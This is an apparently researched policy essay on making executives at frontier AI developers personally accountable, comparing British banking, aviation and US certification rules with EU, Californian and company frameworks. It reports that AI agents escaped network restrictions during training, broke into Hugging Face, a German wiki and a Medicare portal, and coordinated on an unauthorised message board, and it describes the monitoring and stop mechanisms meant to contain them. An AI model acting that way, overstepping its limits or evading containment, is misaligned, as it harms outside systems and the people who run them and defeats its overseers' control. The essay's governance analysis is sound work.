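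Under the code, the head of research cannot also be the executive who monitors research. European aviation rules likewise separate the compliance monitoring manager from maintenance. The code also commits companies to giving these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, much as an accountable manager is expected under aviation law to be able to pay for safe work.

However, no regulator approves the people the company picks, and the code sets no test of personal fault. The European Commission can fine the company that provides a model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it cannot fine individuals at the company, such as the head of research.

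OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both SB 53 and the European code, assigns responsibility to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the code. The Irish company's board oversees severe risks for EU purposes. The framework lists several executives who can propose changes to it, including the head of preparedness and the chief information security officer, but makes none of them answerable for a particular risk. For the purposes of the code, the document is only a public summary, so the full version may be more specific.

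OpenAI's Irish board oversees the risks of models that the company develops mainly in the United States. The board may be able to keep a model off the European market, but it probably has much less say over how the company trains it. A British bank was in a similar position when its foreign parent chose the date for moving its customers' accounts.

For "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, the AI Act itself requires the provider to draw up a signed declaration that the system conforms to the Act, giving the signatory's name and job. The organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. According to *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026), the EU has postponed the start of these duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.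 Because the duties apply to particular uses of AI, they would not by themselves make an executive at a frontier developer answerable for its most capable model.

### Proposals in Washington

The clearest American proposal for a named officer is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It calls for a federal law covering companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for these companies' safety frameworks and send examiners to check them, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. Each company would have to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its framework.

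ARI devotes one sentence to this officer and doesn't mention vetting, personal penalties, or power over budgets or releases. Congress would therefore have to settle these questions, which take up most of the British and aviation rules. Otherwise, a developer could appoint a compliance manager who keeps the document up to date but has no influence over the research it describes.

ARI is more specific about government officials. Under its proposal, only senior officials in offices named by the law could order an emergency halt to a model's development or use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI says the Trump administration, by contrast, now regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, a developer's chief executive may approve a release and still have to wait for an official whose role is not defined in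 any statute.

Members of the House introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organisations" to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The essay objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own auditors. It describes duties for the developer and the verifier, but no separate role for an executive.

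Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in 2026 under which it can approve up to five outside verifiers, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. An outside verifier can tell the government that a developer's tests were poor, but someone inside the company still has to decide whether to spend another month on better tests.

Developers have published their own plans for federal law. OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Until Congress acts, it supports state legislation, including California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors. It also wants common industry standards and compatible international ones. Its priorities do not include making an executive personally answerable.

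### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

Companies have their own rules about who approves a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

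The advisory group can therefore argue against a release but cannot block one if the chief executive disagrees. The board committee can halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's change of corporate structure. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review.

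The campaign calls this "limited evidence" that the committee is trying to do its job, a concession that is somewhat more credible because it comes from a critic. Kolter's wording doesn't make clear whether the committee ordered the delays or asked for them and got them. The difference would matter if a chief executive ever refused.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a more detailed process. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The advisory group may examine the decision at each stage, and the board committee oversees the process.

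The review before staff use matters because staff use is when a model first leaves its isolated research environment and can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. A rule that required an executive's approval only for public releases would not cover this step.

Someone may also need to stop a model that is still in training. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

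OpenAI now has a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Training stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. For less obvious dangers, a person still has to give the order. If an engineer on night duty needs a vice-president's permission, finding one could easily take far longer than 35 seconds.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those in these industries.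 The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod missed the hot pipe that destroyed the aircraft. Whoever approves such a document has to test its argument, which takes time and technical knowledge.

### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic has given one person the title of responsible scaling officer, which sounds much like "accountable manager". Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the officer's job is to reduce catastrophic risk by making sure the policy works. The officer approves relevant decisions to train or deploy models, monitors whether the work has enough resources, handles reports that the company has broken the policy, and tells the board about serious breaches.

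The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on the most important questions, such as whether a model's safeguards are good enough. This gives the officer more power than OpenAI's advisory group, which only makes recommendations. It also makes two people accountable for the same decision, as British senior managers are when they share a responsibility.

When Anthropic published that version, it announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over the role. Someone so senior is more likely to be heard than a compliance manager, but a chief scientist also has an interest in the success of the models he is judging. To address this conflict, the European code calls for a second executive who monitors the risks and does not run research.

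### When a company breaks its own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these rules themselves and can rewrite them. SB 53 limits this freedom a little. A large developer must follow its published framework, and if it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a framework required a safety officer to approve every release and the chief executive released a model without asking, California could seek a penalty from the company. The chief executive would owe no penalty, and neither would a safety officer who approved a model without reading the test results.

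Even the company's legal liability depends on which document contains the promise. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework that SB 53 requires, and that document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on its deployment decisions. If OpenAI ignored a step that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*, its lawyers could argue that it had not violated the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

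### British banks that use AI

The SM&CR already makes some executives answerable for AI, but only at financial firms. The FCA and PRA considered creating a separate responsibility for AI a few years ago, but most of the feedback was against it. According to Noon, an emeritus professor who advises boards on AI, they instead confirmed that the senior manager in charge of a business area answers for the AI used there, even if the manager's job description hasn't been changed to include it.

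Suppose the invented bank uses an AI model to decide on personal loans, and the model wrongly rejects thousands of applicants. Helen Price, the head of retail banking, is accountable for lending decisions, including the model's. If the fault began when engineers installed the model, regulators might also look at Sanjay Mehta, who runs technology. Ruth Lowe, who manages outsourcing, may have to explain how the bank checked the supplier.

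The regulator would have to prove that Price did not take reasonable steps to oversee the system. Noon warns that managers in Price's position must be able to show that they did, which is sensible advice but overstates the legal burden. A wrong decision by the model is also not automatically a breach of the rules.

He also finds that many organisations have an AI policy but no one who could say without checking who is accountable if a particular system causes harm. He recommends a register of AI risks with a named owner for each, and regular reviews that involve real discussion. At the invented bank, such a register might show that Price thinks Mehta's team is testing the loan model for bias, while Mehta's team thinks the supplier has already done it.

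### What counts as reasonable oversight of a model?

Managers know they answer for AI but are less sure what regulators expect them to do. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to explain, by the end of the year, how much assurance senior managers need before they can rely on an AI system. The same month, the FCA launched the Mills Review, in which Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, is examining how advanced AI could change retail financial services and how regulators should respond.

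In the autumn the FCA published findings on good practice and areas for improvement in firms' use of AI. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, says the findings "shine little light" on what the FCA expects (Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that other lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the regulator detected failings at more than 200 firms.

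Lawyers gain work when clients worry about enforcement, so their predictions need some caution. Rundle's complaint is more convincing because bankers made a similar one to the FCA in 2019. AI makes the question harder. Price can ask a human loan officer to explain a rejection and judge whether the reason makes sense. A model may produce a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached the decision, so she would also need to test it on many applications.

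The FCA could help by publishing examples of tests it considers adequate for a loan model, and of warning signs that should make a manager switch one off. Without such examples, Price may spend heavily on documents that do not make lending fairer, or avoid a model that would have treated customers better than her staff do.

### The supplier's executives stay outside

The SM&CR does not apply to the company that built Price's model unless that company is itself an authorised financial firm. Even then, it would cover the company's financial business, not its AI research as such. A frontier developer that only sells a model to banks does not need a regulator to approve its head of research, and that person has no statement of responsibilities.

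Price is therefore in much the same position as Carlos Abarca, who relied too heavily on a supplier's assurances at TSB. If she accepts the developer's safety report without asking how the developer tested the model on loan applications, regulators can penalise her. She can refuse to use the model or insist on more tests before signing the contract. But she cannot inspect the developer's training runs or delay its next release, and the executives who can do those things do not answer to the FCA.

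## Would a named-executive regime work for AI developers?

A new law could make executives at frontier AI developers personally accountable to a regulator. It would be fairly easy to draft, because existing British, American and aviation rules already contain most of the clauses. But those regimes depend on conditions that the AI industry may lack, such as an experienced regulator and agreement on what counts as careful work.

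### A regulator that can refuse or remove someone

No AI regulator appears to have the power to reject a frontier developer's choice of head of research, so this condition is not met today. A government could give a regulator that power.

In November 2026, Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could "enforce significant penalties" against companies, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a news post, lists six obligations that the government is considering for developers. These include security controls, rapid notification of incidents and independent evaluation of models, but none covers who holds which job. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House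 of Commons report, identifies more basic gaps, including the lack of legal powers to gain access to models. A named-executive regime would need a power to vet executives as well as these more basic powers.

Some critics would not trust a regulator with that power. In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* (2026), the economist Dean Baker doubts that oversight of AI by people like President Trump's cabinet members would be better than none. An official who could remove a chief executive could also threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety. The law could limit this by listing the grounds for removal and allowing appeals to an independent tribunal, like the one that upheld Jes Staley's ban but reduced his fine.

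Distance is another obstacle, because an Australian regulator cannot dismiss an executive in San Francisco. It could, however, require a developer to name an executive acceptable to the regulator before doing business in Australia, much as European regulators set conditions for American repair stations that want European approval. A developer would probably accept this requirement to stay in a large market but might leave a small one.

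### Authority over computing power and releases

At a frontier developer, the most important budget is computing power. An executive who is accountable for safety must be able to move chips from training to testing, and to hold back a model that customers are waiting for. A chief executive can normally do both, but a head of safety may only be able to ask for them to be done.

Founder control affects how much authority anyone else can have. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the structure in Anthropic's filing to go public. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a company that holds a single share, so public shareholders will have almost no control.

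This at least makes clear whom the law should name. Anthropic made a co-founder, Jared Kaplan, its responsible scaling officer. An outsider with the same title would depend more on the founders' goodwill, or on the board's willingness to overrule them.

It also makes removal less effective. A regulator could ban a founder from serving as chief executive, but the ban would not by itself take away the founder's part in the controlling vote. That vote ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. British law addresses the same problem in banking by also requiring a regulator's approval for anyone who wants to acquire 10% or more of a bank. An AI law would need a similar rule, or a banned founder could keep much of the power the ban was meant to remove.

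The condition is met if the law names the chief executive or requires proof that someone else has equivalent power over chips and releases, but not if the company can choose a compliance officer instead.

### A standard of care while the methods are unsettled

An executive can take every step that competent colleagues would take and still preside over a disaster. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argues that frontier development is highly risky even with safeguards. Developers have no agreed tests that would prove a model safe, so a regulator could not fault an executive for omitting such a test. Bank managers have a milder version of this problem. Rundle and others complain that the FCA has not explained how managers should oversee the AI models they buy.

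Much of the work is better understood, though. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, reports that Anthropic found its models had broken into outside systems from test environments it had failed to seal "due to a misunderstanding". Engineers already know how to check whether a computer can reach the internet, record what a program does, and raise an alarm when it does something forbidden.

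A regulator could therefore set a standard now for containing models, monitoring them and reporting breaches. It could judge an executive as the PRA judged Carlos Abarca, by the questions he failed to ask. A chief executive without an engineering degree can ask the head of research whether any model has tried to get out of its environment. The condition is not yet met for the harder question of whether a model will behave well once it is released. There, a regulator could ask only whether the executive weighed the evidence honestly and delayed the release when there was too little of it.

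### Seeing breaches before a disaster

The incidents of 2026 suggest that breaches are hard to see from outside and developers can miss them too. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI had been alerted, according to people familiar with the investigation quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Earlier in the year, another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed that incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (Nolan, 2026).

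But the developers already had the evidence in their records. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched records of billions of training and evaluation runs and found more intrusions. Anthropic reviewed its own runs and found three that it had not noticed. Bank investigators often have to reconstruct a conversation from two people's memories. An agent's commands can leave a complete log, but the difficulty is getting someone to read it in time.

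The law could create this condition by requiring developers to search their logs and report what they find by a deadline. Existing law is weak on reporting. According to Slabe, the lawyers Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded that arguably none of the new US state laws on AI required a report of the Hugging Face attack.

### Punishing people who are already rich

British regulators set fines for senior managers as a percentage of income. A founder with a $100,000 salary and $5 billion in shares would pay $10,000 if fined 10% of salary. Even a $1 million fine would take only 0.02% of the founder's fortune. The Sarbanes-Oxley rule on repaying bonuses would not help much either, since a founder's wealth comes mainly from shares acquired years earlier.

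For most executives, the larger threat is losing their career. Many founders are rich enough to retire but have chosen to keep working, so they presumably value the work or the influence, which they could not buy back after a ban. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Fortune reports that they can do so without losing their controlling vote. People willing to give up most of their money may still care a great deal about who runs the company.

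Prison would also matter to them. Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, calls for personal legal consequences for AI executives who knowingly put the public at risk. Limiting liability to knowing conduct would repeat the weakness of section 906, which does not reach an officer who avoids finding out. Fines therefore fail this condition, but bans could meet it if a legislature created them and closed the loophole for controlling owners.

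### When AI agents make the decisions

Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. In an investigation that Slabe cites, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. No executive could have approved every action the agents took.

Under the British duty of responsibility, an executive can be liable for failing to prevent a breach. But the regulator must first prove that the firm broke a rule, and many legal rules were written for human wrongdoers. An AI agent is not an employee, and in law it has no intentions. A new rule could avoid this problem by specifying the required result, for example: "A developer must keep its models out of systems they have no permission to enter." If a model entered such a system, the company would be in breach, and the regulator could then ask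 what the named executive had done to prevent it.

In *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026), the corporate law professor Petrin partly supports this approach. He thinks cases in which nobody is accountable are likely to be rare, because harm from AI can usually be traced to failures in areas such as design, training, testing or supervision. A company can assign these jobs to people.

AI agents may weaken accountability among the people below the executive more than they weaken the case against the executive. An officer who signs a certification relies on managers who could lose their jobs over a false assurance. An agent that monitors the training runs and writes the summary faces no such risk. The condition holds if the executive has to set limits in advance and check that they work, but a regime that relied on agents to vouch for other agents would be much weaker.

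### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model. It did not intend to release the model and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics, including how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account. The model had trouble finding the answer. It found a way into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, copied internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. The company's models also gained access to other Australian government systems that month, in one case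 with an access key that someone had left exposed.

Documents released in parliament, set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), establish what happened next:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing past runs |
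| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the flaw is real |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out |

OpenAI therefore took nearly eight weeks to discover the breach and another four to report it. It had wanted to finish investigating before it gave a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The government's own inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. (PM&C is the Department of the Prime Minister and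 Cabinet.)

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister in September, apparently without raising the breach. He was absent when a parliamentary committee questioned the company on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and apologised instead. No law specified who at OpenAI had to answer, so the company could choose who would.

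### The same breach under three designs

Each of the three regimes would have put different duties on OpenAI's executives. This outline assumes that a regulator with authority over the company already existed:

| | UK-style statement | Signed certification | Accountable manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The head of research answers for keeping models contained, and the security chief for detecting escapes | The chief executive and head of research vouch every quarter for the controls that detect intrusions | The chief executive pays for monitoring, and a safety manager assesses the risk of live internet access |
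| During | The head of research should already have arranged for someone to be able to stop the run | No duty | Staff on duty can stop the run without asking permission |
| After | The security chief must tell the regulator promptly | The officers disclose the breach in their next report | The company reports within 72 hours, and the chief executive funds the repairs |
| What it could miss | A duty that nobody thought to assign | A breach that nobody has found yet | A hazard that nobody has reported |

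**The statement of responsibilities.** The main entry for the head of research might read: *Responsible for keeping models in training and testing within the systems they have permission to use, including network access, monitoring and the power to stop a run.*

Under a named-executive regime, a regulator would have known whom to contact after the breach. It could also have questioned the security chief about the four weeks before the email if the regime had a rule like Britain's, which requires senior managers to tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. A failure to disclose would have been fairly easy to prove, since OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August.

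A case against the head of research would have been harder to make. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident", and the executive could argue that no competent person would have expected a search for medicine statistics to end in a break-in. That argument would mostly fail if the executive knew by June that OpenAI's agents had taken over the German wiki.

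The statement could also have left a gap. Before 2026, a company listing its security duties would naturally have thought of attacks on its own systems. It might have made its security chief responsible for keeping hackers out and its head of research responsible for the quality of the models, but assigned nobody to look for attacks by its models on others.

**The certification.** An officer might sign this every quarter: *Based on my knowledge, this report lists every case in which our models entered an outside system without permission. I am responsible for the controls that find such cases, and I have tested them.*

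The second sentence would have been the useful one, because OpenAI found the June breach only by searching old records after a different attack. A chief executive preparing to sign in the spring might have asked how the company would know if a model had broken into something. A truthful answer could have exposed this weakness in detection before June.

The timing shows how much the first sentence would depend on luck. If the law gave companies 45 days after each quarter to report, as US rules on company accounts do, the report covering June would have been due on 14 August. The security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. An officer who signed on 11 August might not have known about it, while one who signed on 14 August would have had to disclose it if the news had reached the top of the company within two days.

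Requiring an officer to sign the email might also have improved it. On 10 September, OpenAI's security team wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open computer systems. On 28 September, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The team may have learned more in between. But an officer who had to sign the first account would have had a reason to ask how thorough the search had been, and a duty to correct the account when the findings changed. The officer might also have delayed the email another week while lawyers checked it.

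**The accountable manager.** The chief executive would sign a commitment such as: *I have the authority to pay for safe training and testing, and to halt either. I understand that the regulator can suspend our permission to train if we do not meet its rules.*

This design would have had the best chance of preventing the breach. A safety manager would have had to ask what could go wrong when a persistent agent with live internet access could not find an answer. Someone would also have had to decide in advance what counted as a near miss. Just before entering the Medicare portal, the agent tried and failed to get restricted data from another agency. If the monitoring system had stopped the run after that failed attempt, the agent might never have reached Medicare. The whole episode took about an hour in the early morning, Australian time, so a rule requiring the chief executive's approval to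 stop the agent would have been useless.

European and British aviation rules require an organisation to report a serious incident within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If that period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it sent the email.

However, a safety management system relies on reports like the one the mechanic Ian Doyle filed about his loose fitting. The agent filed no such report, and its supervisors did not know there was anything to admit. The design also has no test for whether an individual is to blame, so the regulator could suspend OpenAI's permission to train models but could not fine the chief executive for underfunding the monitoring.

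None of the three designs would have fixed the flaw in the Medicare portal, made Services Australia read its inbox sooner, or shortened the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office.

### The case for naming executives

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argued after the breach that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable. "It's almost impossible to fine them enough," he said of the companies, according to Bot Mutiny. A company that expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from being first can treat even a large fine as a cost of doing business, but a convicted executive would have to serve any prison sentence personally.

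Baker reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He would prefer sensible regulation but does not expect it from the present US government, so he wants both companies and their managers to fear prosecution under existing laws. He notes that the law "does not begin and end with Trump's Justice Department". His proposal is quicker to adopt than a British-style regime because prosecutors do not have to design a licensing system or judge every model in advance.

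Both arguments are for punishing executives, which is not quite the same as naming them beforehand, but they make naming more valuable. Without named executives, prosecutors who wanted to charge someone over the Medicare breach would have to find out who decided to give the model live internet access, who could have stopped it, and who delayed the email. At a company where hundreds of researchers start training runs, there might be no particular person who decided to give the model that access.

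British and American regulators have had powers over named people for years but have seldom used them. Regulators could also seldom use such powers under a new AI law, in which case the threat that Walsh and Baker want would be mostly nominal.

### The case against

Petrin offers the most developed alternative. He suggests that AI may eventually push the law towards judging companies as a whole, with managers' personal fault playing "a marginal role". Some American courts already add together the actions or knowledge of several employees and treat the total as the company's own. Petrin would extend this approach to AI by asking whether the whole enterprise met an objective standard of care. This would address the problem of many hands, because courts would no longer need to find a single person who did enough wrong to be blamed.

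Petrin's argument is strong when careful people together cause a harm that none of them could have foreseen. It is less persuasive about the Medicare breach, where particular jobs went undone for weeks. He is also describing a long-term possibility, and does not think AI has yet transformed the duties of directors and officers.

Quiggin (2026), in *We don’t need to panic about AI*, also puts responsibility on the company. He compares the breach with failures at the telecoms companies Telstra and Optus that left Australians unable to call the emergency services. He points out that nobody blamed the computers for those outages, and says nobody should blame the AI agent for the breach. Naming an executive is compatible with that view, because the company would still answer for the breach. But a developer that can no longer blame the model might instead blame the named executive, such as its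 head of safety.

A more practical objection is that personal liability could discourage the kind of search that uncovered the breach. OpenAI reviewed its old training runs after the Hugging Face attack, and no law appears to have required it to. An executive who could be banned or imprisoned for whatever the search found would have had a good reason not to order it. Apparently with this danger in mind, the Australian review recommended that the government explore ways to support timely reporting of incidents and near misses, such as protection for developers that disclose them. A law that named executives would need to go further and require such searches, so that an executive risked more by not searching than by finding a problem.

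### Strict liability, corporate crime and outside checks

Other proposals would put the pressure on the company instead, or bring in someone from outside to check its work:

| Proposal | Is taking care a defence? | Would it have covered the Medicare breach? | Beside a named executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for catastrophes (Future of Life Institute) | No | No, the harm was too small | Complements |
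| Strict liability for any damage (Gabriel Weil) | No | Yes, for any losses that the agency could prove | Could partly replace |
| Crime of failing to prevent harm (Darryl Slabe) | Yes, if the company proves it | Only if the harm passed a legal threshold | Complements |
| Independent verification | Does not arise | It might have found the weak monitoring beforehand | Complements |

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The bill covers events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that an AI model had acted on its own, or use contracts to pass the cost to smaller companies that build on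 their models.

According to Slabe, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal would set no such threshold. Weil compares frontier development to keeping wild animals, whose owners must pay for damage even if they built a good fence. Under that proposal, Services Australia could have claimed the cost of investigating the breach and securing its portal.

Strict liability comes closest to making a named executive unnecessary. It removes the need to decide what counts as reasonable care, which is the hardest condition for AI developers to meet. A company that must pay for every accident has its own reasons to choose careful managers and dismiss careless ones, and no regulator has to vet them.

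That reasoning works best when the company can pay and its owners can control it. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion causes $2 trillion of damage. It can pay at most a quarter of that, so at least $1.5 trillion of the harm adds nothing to the threat of liability. At Anthropic, public shareholders who feared a huge claim could sell their shares but could not replace the managers. The founders would lose money too, which should make them more careful, but they may also be the people most confident that nothing will go wrong. When the harm is more than the company can pay for, the law still needs some power over the people who make the decisions. The Institute's bill deals only with catastrophes, so it would leave smaller warnings such as the Medicare breach to other laws.

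Criminal law could also target the company. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a US bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. The Australian review suggested an offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

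Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser, has worked out such an offence in more detail. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed it. Using a system internally would count as deploying it. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. He based this on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, and argues that the company should bear the burden of proof because it has the evidence.

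Britain abandoned a similar burden for senior managers in 2015, partly because critics thought it unfair to individuals. The burden is easier to justify for a company, which cannot go to prison and controls its own records. OpenAI would have struggled to meet it over the Medicare breach because it had run a model with reduced safeguards on the live internet and failed to notice a break-in for nearly eight weeks.

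This offence would fit well with a named executive. A company that must prove its precautions needs someone to organise them and keep the evidence, and a conviction would help a regulator to establish the company's breach. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave. Punishing the company does not rule out punishing the people who run it. Under workplace manslaughter laws that Slabe helped to introduce in Australia, a negligent employer can be fined tens of millions and its officers can go to prison for up to 25 years.

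Independent verification serves a different purpose because it can reveal weaknesses in a developer's safeguards. Australia wants its AI Safety Institute to assess models, and plans penalties for companies that refuse independent checks. If an outside tester had tried to reach the internet from OpenAI's training environment in May, they could have shown the chief executive how little would stop a model from doing so. Such a warning would also have helped a regulator later, because an executive who ignored it could hardly claim to have taken reasonable steps.

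But a verifier cannot pay for better monitoring or cancel a training run, so someone inside the company still has to act on the results. The executive may also treat a favourable report as a substitute for asking questions, as Abarca treated the letter from his supplier. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people capable of doing these checks would come from. If there are too few, a developer could pass an inspection by someone who did not know where to look, and its named executive could show the regulator a signed report.
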